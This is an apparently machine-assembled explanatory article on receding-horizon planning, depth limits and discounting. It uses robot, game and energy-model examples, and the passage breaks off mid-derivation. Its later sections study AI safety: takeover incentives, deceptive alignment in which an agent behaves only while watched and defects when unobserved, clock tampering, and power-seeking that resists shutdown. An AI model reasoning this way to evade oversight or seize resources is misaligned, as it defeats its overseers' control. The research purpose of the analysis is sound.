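# Limiting how far ahead an AI system plans: receding horizons and search-depth limits as alternatives to discounting

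## What does it mean to limit how far ahead a planner looks?

A planner is a program that chooses an action by predicting what each possible action would lead to. Chess programs are planners, as are the controllers that run chemical plants or steer self-driving cars. No program can predict forever, so its designer has to decide how much of the future will count. One way is discounting, which gives each later reward a smaller weight than the one before it. The other is a receding horizon, usually called a depth limit in game programs, which stops the prediction after a fixed number of steps. The system takes one action, then predicts the same number of steps ahead from wherever it ends up.

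Engineers adopted the receding horizon because it shrinks problems that nobody can solve exactly into ones that a computer can solve in time. AI safety researchers are interested in it for a different reason. A system that reasons only a few steps ahead would seem to have little use for a scheme that benefits it much later, so the limit might also make the system safer. Whether it does depends on what the limit prevents, and the word "horizon" is used loosely. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses "planning horizon" for how far into the future an agent looks when it decides what to do. It calls an agent that looks one step ahead greedy or myopic. At the other extreme are processes that never end, such as a legged robot's balancing, which must continue even when the robot is steady.

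### A delivery robot's problem

A delivery robot carrying one parcel is on a straight pavement, where each move takes it one cell left or right. A parcel locker is two cells to its left, and the customer's door is five cells to its right. Leaving the parcel in the locker earns 2 points, delivering it to the door earns 10, and either one ends the job.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, which here is just the cell the robot is in. An *action* is a move left or right, and the *reward* is the points that an action earns. Control engineers usually minimise costs, while machine-learning researchers maximise rewards, but the two are equivalent because a cost is a negative reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "always go right".

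The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. The *value function* gives the total discounted reward to expect from each state under a given policy. Suppose γ is 0.9. The robot reaches the door on its fifth move, so always going right is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56. The locker, reached on the second move, is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Always going right is the best policy, so about 6.56 is the highest value possible from the starting cell.

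The *Bellman equation* ties the best value of a state, V*, to the best values of the states next to it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, V^*(s') \,\big]$$

Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. If the next state depends on chance, the last term becomes an average over the states that might follow. For the robot, the cell to the right has a best value of 7.29. The cell to the left has 5.90, because the robot's best plan from there is to turn round and head for the door. Discounted by one step, these values are 6.56 and 5.31, so moving right is the better action.

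Anyone who has V* therefore never needs to look more than one step ahead, but V* can be hard to compute. The exact method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the end and calculates a value for every state at every time step. This is easy for eight cells of pavement, but it can be infeasible for a continuous or very large set of states, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Dividing the states into a grid is only a partial solution, because the work grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

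### One cycle of model predictive control

Model predictive control, or MPC, is the control engineers' name for planning with a receding horizon. It does without the full table of values and makes a new short plan at every time step. One cycle, with a *lookahead depth* of H steps, goes like this:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use a model of the system to simulate where different sequences of H actions would lead.
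3. Choose the sequence with the best total.
4. Carry out the first action of that sequence.
5. Discard the other H − 1 actions, measure again, and start over.

With H = 3, the delivery robot ignores any reward after its third move. Of the eight possible sequences of three moves, only those that begin with two steps left earn anything. The robot steps left, plans again, and leaves the parcel at the locker, now one move away. With H = 5, the same procedure takes the robot to the door. The robot would also reach the door with H = 3 if it started two cells further to the right. The horizon is measured from the robot's current position, so the rewards it includes depend on where the robot is.

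Gammelli and colleagues argue that throwing away most of each plan, though it looks wasteful, is what lets the planner use new measurements. If a pedestrian steps onto the pavement after the first move, the old second and third moves are based on outdated information. The researchers add that engineers who compute a whole route in advance do something similar in practice, since they keep re-optimising it as the robot moves.

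Real controllers rarely list sequences one by one, because quantities such as steering angles and valve settings are continuous. Instead, a numerical solver handles steps 2 and 3 together. In the classic case, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, and the cost is quadratic. The problem is then convex, so any plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. The solver also accounts directly for hard limits, such as a maximum temperature. On current hardware, robots can run this loop tens or hundreds of times a second.

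### Game search, and why it is the same thing

A chess program cannot search every line to checkmate, so it generates its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on, down to some depth. The positions where it stops are the leaves of the search tree, and an evaluator scores each one by estimating how good it is for the program. The program then works back up the tree, assuming that the opponent will choose the move with the lowest score and that it will choose the one with the highest. It plays the move that comes out with the highest score and, after the opponent replies, searches again from the new position. It discards the rest of the line it had worked out, as MPC discards the rest of its planned actions.

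Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the resemblance runs deep, and that the two fields built one architecture under different names. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its policy from the rewards it collects.) In the notation used so far, both look for the actions that maximise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, r(s_k, a_k) \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat V(s_H)$$

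where s₀ is the current state and each later state is the model's prediction. The sum covers the H steps that the planner simulates. The last term, $\hat V(s_H)$, is the *leaf value*: an estimate of everything after the last simulated step. Control engineers call it the terminal cost.

The leaf value matters a great deal for any attempt to limit foresight, because a good one can account for rewards from far beyond step H. With V* at the leaves, the robot with H = 3 walks right, towards a door that its simulation never reaches. Designers can set the leaf value to zero, which *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes as a widely used choice that matters less as the horizon grows. They can also estimate the value by running a simple fixed policy forward in simulation, or by training a neural network beforehand.

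AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go through self-play, uses the last of these methods. It searches far ahead but selectively, dropping some lines early, and a neural network scores the positions where the search stops. Gerald Tesauro's 1990s backgammon program TD-Gammon could look only one or two moves ahead in full, because the dice multiply the number of possible continuations. Its 1996 version compensated with what Tesauro called a rollout, in which the program played many games from each candidate position using a simpler version of itself, stopped them after a number of moves, and averaged the scores of the positions reached. Bertsekas interprets AlphaZero, TD-Gammon and MPC as "on-line play" (the search at the moment of decision) that relies on "off-line training" (whatever produced the leaf values beforehand).

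The comparison is imperfect because AlphaZero plans against an opponent who will choose the most damaging reply, whereas standard MPC plans for a system whose next state the model predicts. Bertsekas acknowledges that the match would be closer if AlphaZero faced one known opponent whose moves it could predict exactly. The difference matters little for how far ahead a system looks, since both kinds of program stop at a chosen depth and use an estimate of what comes after.

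The idea has no single inventor. Bertsekas calls it part of the folklore of optimal control and operations research, going back to the 1960s and 1970s, and notes that related ideas arose independently in computer science, in work on search, planning and games. The name model predictive control (MPC) comes from the process industries. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) traces the start of MPC to Richalet and colleagues, who in the late 1970s wrote of "Model Predictive Heuristic Control" for industrial processes with many variables. According to Gammelli and colleagues, the method suited chemical plants because engineers could write safety limits straight into the optimisation and the processes were slow enough for the computers of the day to keep up. The early versions had few guarantees, and the theory of when such a controller keeps a system stable came later.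 In operations research and power-grid operation, the usual name is still "rolling horizon". *On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling* (2025), which deals with energy storage, treats rolling-horizon optimisation and MPC as the same procedure.

### Five limits that pass for a short horizon

People who describe a system as short-sighted may have any of five limits in mind. Each one bounds something different.

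| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead depth (H) | The steps simulated in one round of planning | How many rounds follow, and what the leaf values contain |
| Fixed deadline (T) | The moment after which no reward counts | How far ahead the system plans before that moment |
| Length of training episodes | How long one stretch of practice lasts | How far ahead the finished policy takes rewards into account |
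| Computing budget | The calculation spent on a decision | How deep any single line of the search goes |
| Discount factor (γ) | The weight of each later reward | How many steps have some weight |

A receding horizon and a fixed deadline both give a planner a finite number of steps, but the deadline gets closer with every action while the receding horizon stays the same distance away. A toy problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step, and the game ends after T steps. An agent that tracks the remaining time can learn the best policy, which is to stay in A for T − 1 steps and jump on the last step.

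In the same game, a receding-horizon planner with no leaf value and no deadline in its model never jumps if H is 2 or more. Its best plan is always to jump on the last step of its horizon, so it stays where it is, plans again and finds the same plan. If H is 1, it jumps immediately and is penalized for the rest of the game. Under a deadline, the right action depends on the time, but a planner whose horizon, model and leaf values stay the same always does the same thing in the same state. Reiter and colleagues note that a designer can handle the dependence on time by adding a clock to the state.

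The length of training episodes is the limit most easily mistaken for a planning horizon. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually train an agent in short runs and then reset it, often only to give it a wider variety of situations. Pardo and colleagues showed that the consequences depend on how the algorithm treats the cutoff. If it treats the cutoff as a real ending, with zero reward afterwards, the agent can learn to exploit it. A simulated one-legged robot that had the remaining time among its inputs learned to throw itself forward and fall as time ran out, for the extra distance. If the algorithm instead adds the estimated value of the state where the run stopped, the agent learns to carry on. With this correction, the same kind of robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours, so training in 200-step runs did not give it a 200-step horizon. The correction is a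 kind of leaf value, applied during training.

Standard tools have since adopted this distinction. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library that reports "termination" (the task is over) separately from "truncation" (time ran out). Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, had not clearly separated the two. The paper gives the example of a car race over a set number of laps. If the race itself ends at the finish line, it does not matter that the car would have crashed a second later. If only the training run ends there, the agent should drive as though the race continued, even if that means finishing more slowly.

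In practice, the computing budget often determines how far ahead a planner looks. Reiter and colleagues say that available computing resources typically limit the length of an MPC horizon, and grid operators also face unreliable forecasts. But the same budget can allow very different depths. Suppose every position in a game offers thirty moves and a program may examine a million positions. It can search four moves deep if it considers every move, or twelve if it keeps only the three most promising moves at each position. Caps on a language model's reasoning tokens are budgets of this kind, while a cap on the number of actions it may take works more like a deadline.

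The discount factor γ, the last of the five, gives later rewards less weight but cuts none of them off. Pardo and colleagues introduce it as a mathematical need, because the sum of rewards over an endless future could otherwise grow without bound, whereas over a fixed period γ can be 1. MPC designers, who stop after H steps anyway, usually set it to 1, according to Bertsekas. Practitioners often sum up a discount factor by its *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Rewards at or beyond this horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps about 0.7 per cent.

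## How does cutting off the future differ from discounting it?

Discounting and a receding horizon both attach a weight to each future reward, so the plainest comparison is between the two sets of weights. Let d be the delay of a reward in steps, with d = 0 for whatever the next action earns. Then

$$w_{\text{discount}}(d) = \gamma^d, \qquad w_{\text{cut-off}}(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < H \\ 0 & \text{if } d \ge H \end{cases}$$

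The cut-off weights assume a leaf value of zero, since any other leaf value would put some weight back on the later steps.

A cut-off gives full weight to every reward inside its window and none to later rewards, whereas discounting reduces a reward's weight gradually with delay. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a horizon of H = 10 steps, the weights add up to 10 under either method, but the two planners choose differently. Offered 1 point now or 2 points after nine steps, the discounting planner takes the 1 point, because 2 × 0.9⁹ is only 0.77, and the planner with the cut-off waits for the 2. If the later reward is instead a million points after ten steps, the discounting planner waits, because the reward keeps 35 per cent of its weight, and the planner with the cut-off takes the 1 point, because the later reward falls outside its window. Either planner can therefore be the more short-sighted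 one, depending on the size and timing of the rewards.

Discounting can give noticeable weight to rewards well beyond the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, where that horizon is 100 steps, the weight first drops below 1 per cent at 459 steps. A distant reward can still decide a choice if it is large enough. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away beats an immediate one if it is more than about 38,000 times larger. A cut-off at 100 steps or fewer ignores that distant reward, whatever its size.

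The delivery robot from the previous section is a smaller example of this. With H = 3 it went to the locker for 2 points, and with H = 5 it went to the door for 10. A discounting robot also chooses the locker if 2γ exceeds 10γ⁴, which means γ is below about 0.58. But this threshold falls as the door's reward grows. If the door were worth 1,000 points, γ would have to be below about 0.13 for the discounting robot to choose the locker, whereas the robot with H = 3 would still go there.

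That argument assumes that rewards have no upper limit. If no single reward can exceed 1, then at γ = 0.9 everything from step 100 onwards is worth less than 0.0003 in total, which can change the choice only between options that are almost tied. Discounting alone therefore works much like a cut-off if the designer can cap the rewards, but this isn't guaranteed otherwise.

### Discounting as a chance that everything stops

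The weight γ^d can also be read as the probability that a process is still running after d steps, as *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) shows. (A Markov decision process is the formal name for a problem made of states, actions and rewards, like the robot's.) Suppose rewards are not discounted, but at every step the process ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever has happened so far. It continues with probability γ at each step, so the chance that it is still running after d steps is γ^d. A reward at delay d arrives only if the process has lasted that long, so on average it contributes γ^d times its size. Adding up these contributions gives exactly the discounted sum.

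Discounting by γ can be read as giving the process a probability 1 − γ of ending after each step. The expected number of steps, called the effective horizon, is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). For this reason *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) classes the discounted problem as one of finite but random length, and treats the common label "infinite horizon" as a mistake.

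Reinhardt and colleagues work out which discount factors make sense for real machines by treating γ as the probability that the machine survives each time step. If a controller acts once an hour and the plant has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, then γ^175,200 = 0.7, so γ is about 0.999998. This implies an average life of about 56 years. They conclude that long-lasting engineering systems call for discount factors extremely close to 1. A designer who sets γ = 0.9 for such a plant is therefore choosing how much the future should count rather than predicting when the plant will fail.

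Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, make the same distinction between discount factors that belong to the problem and those that researchers add for convenience. Interest rates belong to the problem, as does the risk that someone shuts a robot down or that bad weather wrecks an engine. They also warn that a constant γ may misrepresent cases where the ending depends on the agent's actions, such as a robot that is more likely to crash the faster it drives. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles such cases by adding a second way for the process to end. Its probability varies with the state and the action, and rewards stop counting once it occurs. A planner can then gain by making that ending less likely, whereas under a constant γ its actions don't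 affect when the process ends.

A cut-off can be interpreted in the same way, as a belief that the process will certainly run for H steps and then stop. This belief may be true if the deadline is fixed, but with a receding horizon it turns out to be false at every step.

### How deep a search must go to match a discounted sum

Many planners discount and cut off at the same time. The question is then how much the cut-off loses. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and some maximum r_max. The most that the planner can miss by stopping after H steps is the sum of the largest possible rewards from step H onwards, each with its discount:

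$$\sum_{k=H}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{\max} = \frac{\gamma^H r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

To keep this below an error ε, the planner needs

$$H \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\!\big(r_{\max} / (\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the highest possible discounted total is 100. Getting within 1 point of the true sum takes 459 steps, the same number as before, because the share of discount weight beyond step H is γ^H. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses this share to define the effective horizon as the number of steps after which half of the weight has gone. This horizon is shorter than 1/(1 − γ), which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon.

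| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps holding half the weight | Steps holding 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

A search that stops at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which sounds like a natural place to stop, leaves out more than a third of the weight. (Readers will also meet a third use of the term. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, mean by it roughly how many steps of search a problem needs when random play scores the leaves, which has nothing to do with γ.)

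If the error in the sum is at most ε, the plan that looks best is at most ε worse than the best plan. Replanning weakens this guarantee, because a receding-horizon planner can make a mistake of up to ε at each step, and the discounted total of those mistakes can reach ε/(1 − γ). To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 point in the example above, the search would have to be 917 steps deep. This is a worst case, and ordinary problems usually need less depth, but the required depth grows quickly as γ approaches 1. For Reinhardt and colleagues' hourly plant, covering even 99 per cent of the weight would take more than two million steps, or about 258 years. Nobody searches that far, which is one reason control engineers put a terminal cost at the end of a short search.

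A low discount factor γ does not avoid the problem, because it changes the planner's objective. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Westenbroek, Castañeda et al., 2022) shows that with standard cost functions, even the best policy may fail to keep a robot stable if γ is too small.

### Plans that fall apart one step later

A planner is *time-consistent* if it still prefers its earlier plan when the time comes to carry it out. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) illustrates time inconsistency with someone who plans to finish a task in two hours and, an hour later, plans to finish it in another two hours.

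*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes the standard laboratory example of time inconsistency. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they take the $100 immediately over $110 the next day, even though only the delay before payment has changed.

A planner that applies the same weights at every step, counted from the present, avoids such reversals only if the weights are exponential. Let w(d) be the weight at delay d, and consider two prizes due one step apart. When their delays are d and d + 1, the later prize is weighted w(d+1)/w(d) times as heavily as the earlier one. A step later, the delays are d − 1 and d, and the ratio is w(d)/w(d−1). If these ratios differ, someone can choose the sizes of the prizes so that the planner's preference flips between the two moments. The ratio must therefore be the same at every delay. If that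 ratio is γ, the weights must be γ^d or some multiple of them.

Lattimore and Hutter credit this result to the economist Robert Strotz, who published it in 1955, and extend it to planners whose weights change as they age. Their condition is that the weights at any later time must be a constant multiple of the original weights on the same future dates. A fixed deadline meets this condition because it always gives a weight of 1 to every date before the deadline and 0 to every date after it.

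A receding horizon fails this test because its ratio is 1 until the edge of the window and then drops to 0. Suppose H = 3 and the planner can have either 5 points at d = 2 or 100 points at d = 3. It sees only the 5 points, so it moves towards them. One step later, the 100 points are within the window and the planner prefers them. If the first move was reversible, the planner loses a step. If it wasn't, the planner is stuck with the 5 points. This reversal is the opposite of the one in the money example, because the planner switches to the larger prize when it comes within range, while people switch to the smaller prize as it gets close.

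*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. A receding-horizon planner fits this description well because it chooses all H actions as though it would carry them out.

Inconsistency doesn't require a sharp edge. Take a process with a constant chance of ending, and suppose that the agent doesn't know what that chance is. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) averages over the possible rates and shows that, for a standard choice of initial uncertainty (a gamma distribution with parameters α and β), the probability of lasting for a time t is

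$$S(t) = \frac{1}{(1 + t/\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

This is a *hyperbolic* curve, which falls fast at first and then slowly, because a process that has lasted a long time probably has a low rate of ending. If the agent treats having survived for a time s as evidence, it updates β to β + s and grows more patient. It is then time-consistent, meaning that its later plans agree with its earlier ones. If it reapplies the original curve at every step without updating β, its plans drift as in the money example.

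Hutter is interested in weights that make an agent more far-sighted with age because they don't require fixing a single time scale in advance. He suggests that people may work like this, seldom planning further ahead than they have already lived. Each weight is attached to a fixed date, so the agent remains consistent as its horizon lengthens.

### A prize that grows while the planner waits

Inconsistency can leave a planner with no reward. Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, at any step, and the prize at step t is t + 1 points, so it can have 1 point now, 2 at the next step, 3 at the one after that, and so on.

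With γ = 0.85, waiting one more step is worthwhile as long as 0.85 × (t + 2) is larger than t + 1. This holds up to t = 4 (5.1 against 5) and fails at t = 5 (5.95 against 6), so the agent cashes in at step 5 and collects 6 points. At every step from 0 to 5, it plans to cash in at step 5.

Now suppose a receding-horizon planner has H = 3, equal weights and no leaf value. At step 0 its horizon covers prizes of 1, 2 and 3, so it plans to wait twice and then collect the prize of 3. At step 1 its horizon covers 2, 3 and 4, so it again plans to wait twice. Like the planner in the previous section that never jumped out of state A, it keeps postponing, and here it never collects anything.

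| Planner | Cashes in at step | Points |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.85, no cut-off | 5 | 6 |
| H = 3, equal weights | never | 0 |
| H = 3 with γ = 0.85 | 5 | 6 |
| Fixed deadline at step 10 | 10 | 11 |
| No discounting and no limit | never | 0 |

With the fixed deadline, the agent waits until step 10 and takes 11 points, because nothing later counts. The third row shows that the cut-off is not the only cause of the problem, since even mild discounting inside the window penalizes waiting, and the planner then stops where the pure discounter does. More generally, Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss from changing plans is small whenever the weights change little from one step to the next. They conclude that cutting off a consistent set of weights does little harm if the cut-off is far enough ahead.

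The example adapts one from Lattimore and Hutter, in which the prize is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, and keeps rising towards 1. An agent with H = 2 postpones taking it forever, which they call the worst possible behaviour that inconsistent weights can produce. Hutter had earlier written that moving horizons can lead to "agents that change their mind", and noted that chess programs use such a horizon anyway, with a heuristic score at the end. Lattimore and Hutter's impression, which they did not test, is that serious trouble is rare in game programs, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

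The last row of the table is unusual because a planner that looks three steps ahead behaves exactly like one that looks ahead without limit and never discounts. For both, waiting always promises more. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a study of an idealised agent called AIXI, gives a similar example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works n days in a row may then take n² days of holiday. If it will live for 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. The longer it expects to live, the longer it should work before resting, so an agent that lives forever never stops working to take its holiday.

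A planner can try to avoid the trap by predicting its own replanning. Lattimore and Hutter examine this by treating the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and looking for a policy from which no single player gains by departing. In the cash-in problem with H = 3, such a policy cashes in at every third step. A player prefers to wait if it knows that one of the next two players will cash in, and cashes in if it knows that neither will. There are three such policies, starting at step 0, 1 or 2, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them. The agent ends up with 1, 2 or 3 points, which is better than nothing but much less than the discounter gets. Lattimore and Hutter take the ambiguity as a further reason to use consistent weights from the start.

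A fixed deadline is consistent and simple, but somebody has to know the date in advance. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that a system's operators often don't, because how long they are willing to run it depends on how well it performs.

### When the cut-off decides which option wins

Energy modelling shows how a cut-off affects real decisions. Researchers use optimisation programs to work out the cheapest set of power plants for a country to build over several decades, and governments draw on the results. The program has to stop at some year, even though the country will still need electricity after it. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews how such studies deal with this mismatch.

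The distortion comes from plants that keep running after the model's final year. As an invented example, suppose a wind farm costs 1,000 to build and 10 a year to run, a gas turbine costs 300 to build and 60 a year to run, and both last 30 years. Over its full life the wind farm costs 1,300 and the turbine 2,100. If the plant opens in 2040 and the model ends in 2050, only ten years of running costs count, so the wind farm costs 1,100 and the turbine 900. The wind farm now looks more expensive only because of where the model stops. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues report the same pattern from earlier work, in which truncation favours gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run, over solar panels, wind turbines and long-lived hydropower.

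Discounting can also reverse this choice. Over the full 30 years, the wind farm is still cheaper at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, with a discounted cost of about 1,154 against 1,222 for the turbine. At 10 per cent the turbine is cheaper, at 866 against 1,094. A high discount rate counts against the wind farm whatever year it is built, while the cut-off does so only if it is built within 14 years of the end, because it takes 14 years to earn back its higher price. Modellers use heavier discounting to soften the effect of the cut-off, since it makes the missing years matter less, but according to the review, higher discount rates also often delay the adoption of low-carbon technology.

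A more direct remedy is the *salvage value*, which credits each plant with what its unused years are worth when the model ends. In the example, two-thirds of each plant's life remains, so the wind farm gets back 667 and the turbine 200. Their costs fall to 433 and 700, making the wind farm cheaper again. A salvage value is equivalent to a leaf value. According to Ruiz Manuel and colleagues, discounting and salvage values together reduce the distortion without removing it in the few studies that measure the effect, and sound treatment usually also requires running the model past the date of interest. Of the 181 studies that gave enough detail, only 15 reported doing so, though others may have done it without mentioning it. The review counted modelling practices and did not rerun any models, so it doesn't establish how many published recommendations would change with a longer horizon.

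In operations research, the *decision horizon* is the shortest planning length at which the cut-off no longer affects the first choice. For many problems, this is the ideal measure for a receding-horizon planner, which only carries out its first choice. The cash-in game is an exception. The right first move there is to wait, whether the deadline is two steps away or two thousand, so a three-step window is long enough to get that move right. But the planner then waits at every step and ends up with nothing.

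## Why might a planner with a short horizon be safer, and what speaks against it?

A short horizon might make a planner safer because many of the behaviours that most worry AI safety researchers require an agent to give something up now for a larger gain later. An agent that gathers money or computing power must spend time on it before it can use either. An agent that disables its off switch interrupts its task so that it can continue afterwards. An agent that deceives its overseers passes up small gains today for larger ones when they can no longer stop it. A planner that ignores everything after H steps has no reason to do any of these things if the gain would take more than H steps to arrive.

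This worry rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as resources or staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement of the idea. The first is that these things would help agents reach their goals, and the second is that agents will therefore pursue them. A short horizon weakens the first claim, because power gained after the horizon ends doesn't help with anything the planner counts.

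Suppose an agent earns 1 point a step by doing its job. It could instead spend 50 steps taking control of more machines, earning nothing meanwhile, and then earn R points a step. A planner with H = 50 and no leaf value keeps to its job however large R is, because the takeover would use up its whole window. An agent that discounts at γ = 0.9 with no cut-off starts the takeover once R is above about 194. This is the main safety advantage of a cut-off over a discount factor, but a slightly longer horizon can remove it. With H = 51, the planner starts the takeover if R is above 51.

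### Deception and the dozen-step claim

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines models that behave well in training as a way of getting power later. He lists three prerequisites for this: the model must understand its situation, have goals that reach beyond the current training episode, and conclude that earning reward now will bring more power to itself or to other AIs. A short horizon, if it works, removes the second prerequisite.

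*Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, applies the idea to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle's utility drops to zero at a set time and stays there. If that time comes after the oracle has thought up a deceptive scheme but before the scheme could succeed, the oracle gains nothing from the scheme. It might even reveal the scheme to its operators if it gained utility immediately by doing so.

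Some supporters of depth limits go further and hold that an agent that cannot plan more than a dozen steps ahead cannot be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well only until it is safe to stop. A small game from another forum post, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, is useful for testing this claim. An agent passes through training steps, where an overseer watches, and then through deployment steps, where nobody does. Breaking the rules ends the game and earns the agent 1 point in training or 4 in deployment. In the post, the agent can't tell training from deployment, but the game is easier to follow if it can.

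The dozen-step claim holds if the agent knows that deployment is 20 steps away. A planner with H = 12 and a mild discount inside its window takes only the 1 point into account, so it breaks the rules immediately, in front of the overseer. According to the post, such early misbehaviour is desirable because it lets the developers discover the bad incentive during training.

Suppose the agent doesn't know when deployment will come, and thinks that each new step has a probability q of being unwatched. Breaking the rules now is worth 1 point. Behaving for one more step and then breaking them is worth γ(1 + 3q), since the agent gets 4 points if nobody is watching and 1 point if somebody is. At γ = 0.99, waiting is better if q is above about 0.3 per cent, for any lookahead depth of 2 or more. The planner makes the same choice at each later step, so it behaves well for as long as somebody watches,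 even if it plans only two steps ahead.

The result depends on the agent losing almost nothing by waiting. If breaking the rules gave it a point at every step, it would lose points by waiting. A depth limit therefore works against schemes that need long preparation and sacrifice reward along the way, but does much less against an agent that only waits for an opportunity.

### Work until a deadline, then shut off

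The simplest proposal of this kind is to give an agent a task for a fixed time and have it shut itself off afterwards. For example, it might maximise the money in a bank account for one day, and then maximise the probability of its own shutdown. The operators may still have specified the goal badly, but the agent has only a day in which to pursue it. Improving its own abilities or resisting shutdown is much less useful over a day than over a decade. Because the deadline is fixed, the time left to plan for shrinks as the day passes, whereas a receding horizon would keep moving forward.

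One objection is that the agent's goal at the deadline changes to shutting down, which could also be dangerous, since getting rid of everyone who might switch it back on would be a reliable way to stay off. The reply is that the agent is rewarded for shutting down once, not for staying off. A related worry is that the agent could gain by tampering with its clock. One suggested remedy is a space probe, launched years earlier, that broadcasts the time with a cryptographic signature the agent can't forge.

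The operators' own longer horizon is a harder problem. An operator who wants the bank balance to keep growing will start a new copy of the agent each day, and each copy earns more if the previous day's copy set up a profitable trade for it. A copy that counts only today's money has no reason to do this, because tomorrow's copy can take the benefit and give nothing back. But if the developers choose among candidate agents by their average daily earnings over 100 days, the candidates that set up trades for their successors will win, and the selection will bring back the long-term behaviour that the deadline was meant to remove.

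Mark Xu's *Open Problems with Myopia* raises the possibility that an agent that cares only about its current time step might still act in ways that benefit later steps, even without selection for such behavior. Copies of the agent at different steps reason alike and know it, so each can expect that its predecessor made the same choice it is about to make. In Xu's example, pressing a button harms the next copy. Each copy does 9 points better if they all refrain from pressing it, so it refrains. This reasoning relies on a contested view of rational choice, since nothing an agent does today can change what its predecessor did yesterday.

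*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, BoMAI, that maximises only the reward of its current episode. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output and types in its rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, not at a fixed time. Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until then, and by that time it has received all the reward it is maximising, so power outside the room is useless to it.

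This design avoids having to guess how fast the agent could act, because the deadline always comes before the agent can affect the outside world. But BoMAI is theoretical. Cohen and colleagues call it "not remotely tractable", since it has to simulate the whole world alongside many rival models of it, and they present it as a template for practical systems. Even if it worked perfectly, it would be indifferent to the outside world rather than careful about it. If the operator followed advice that did harm a year later, that harm would have played no part in BoMAI's choice of advice.

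### How the pull towards power depends on the horizon

The best-known formal results on power-seeking come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well an agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

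Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the quantity bounded as γ approaches 1.

At γ = 0 an optimal agent moves to the neighbouring state with the highest reward. If the rewards of all states are independent draws from the same distribution, every neighbour is equally likely to be the best, so the agent has no general tendency to keep its options open. At any γ above 0, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open as favour closing them. The theorem about avoiding shutdown covers only agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case of γ = 1. Turner and colleagues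 conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

These theorems concern discounting, but a simplified version of their example can be worked out for a cut-off as well. An agent must either shut down, which puts it in one state for good, or enter a room. From the room's entrance it can go on to any of n other states and stay there. Every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Over H steps, the chance that entering the room is the better choice is

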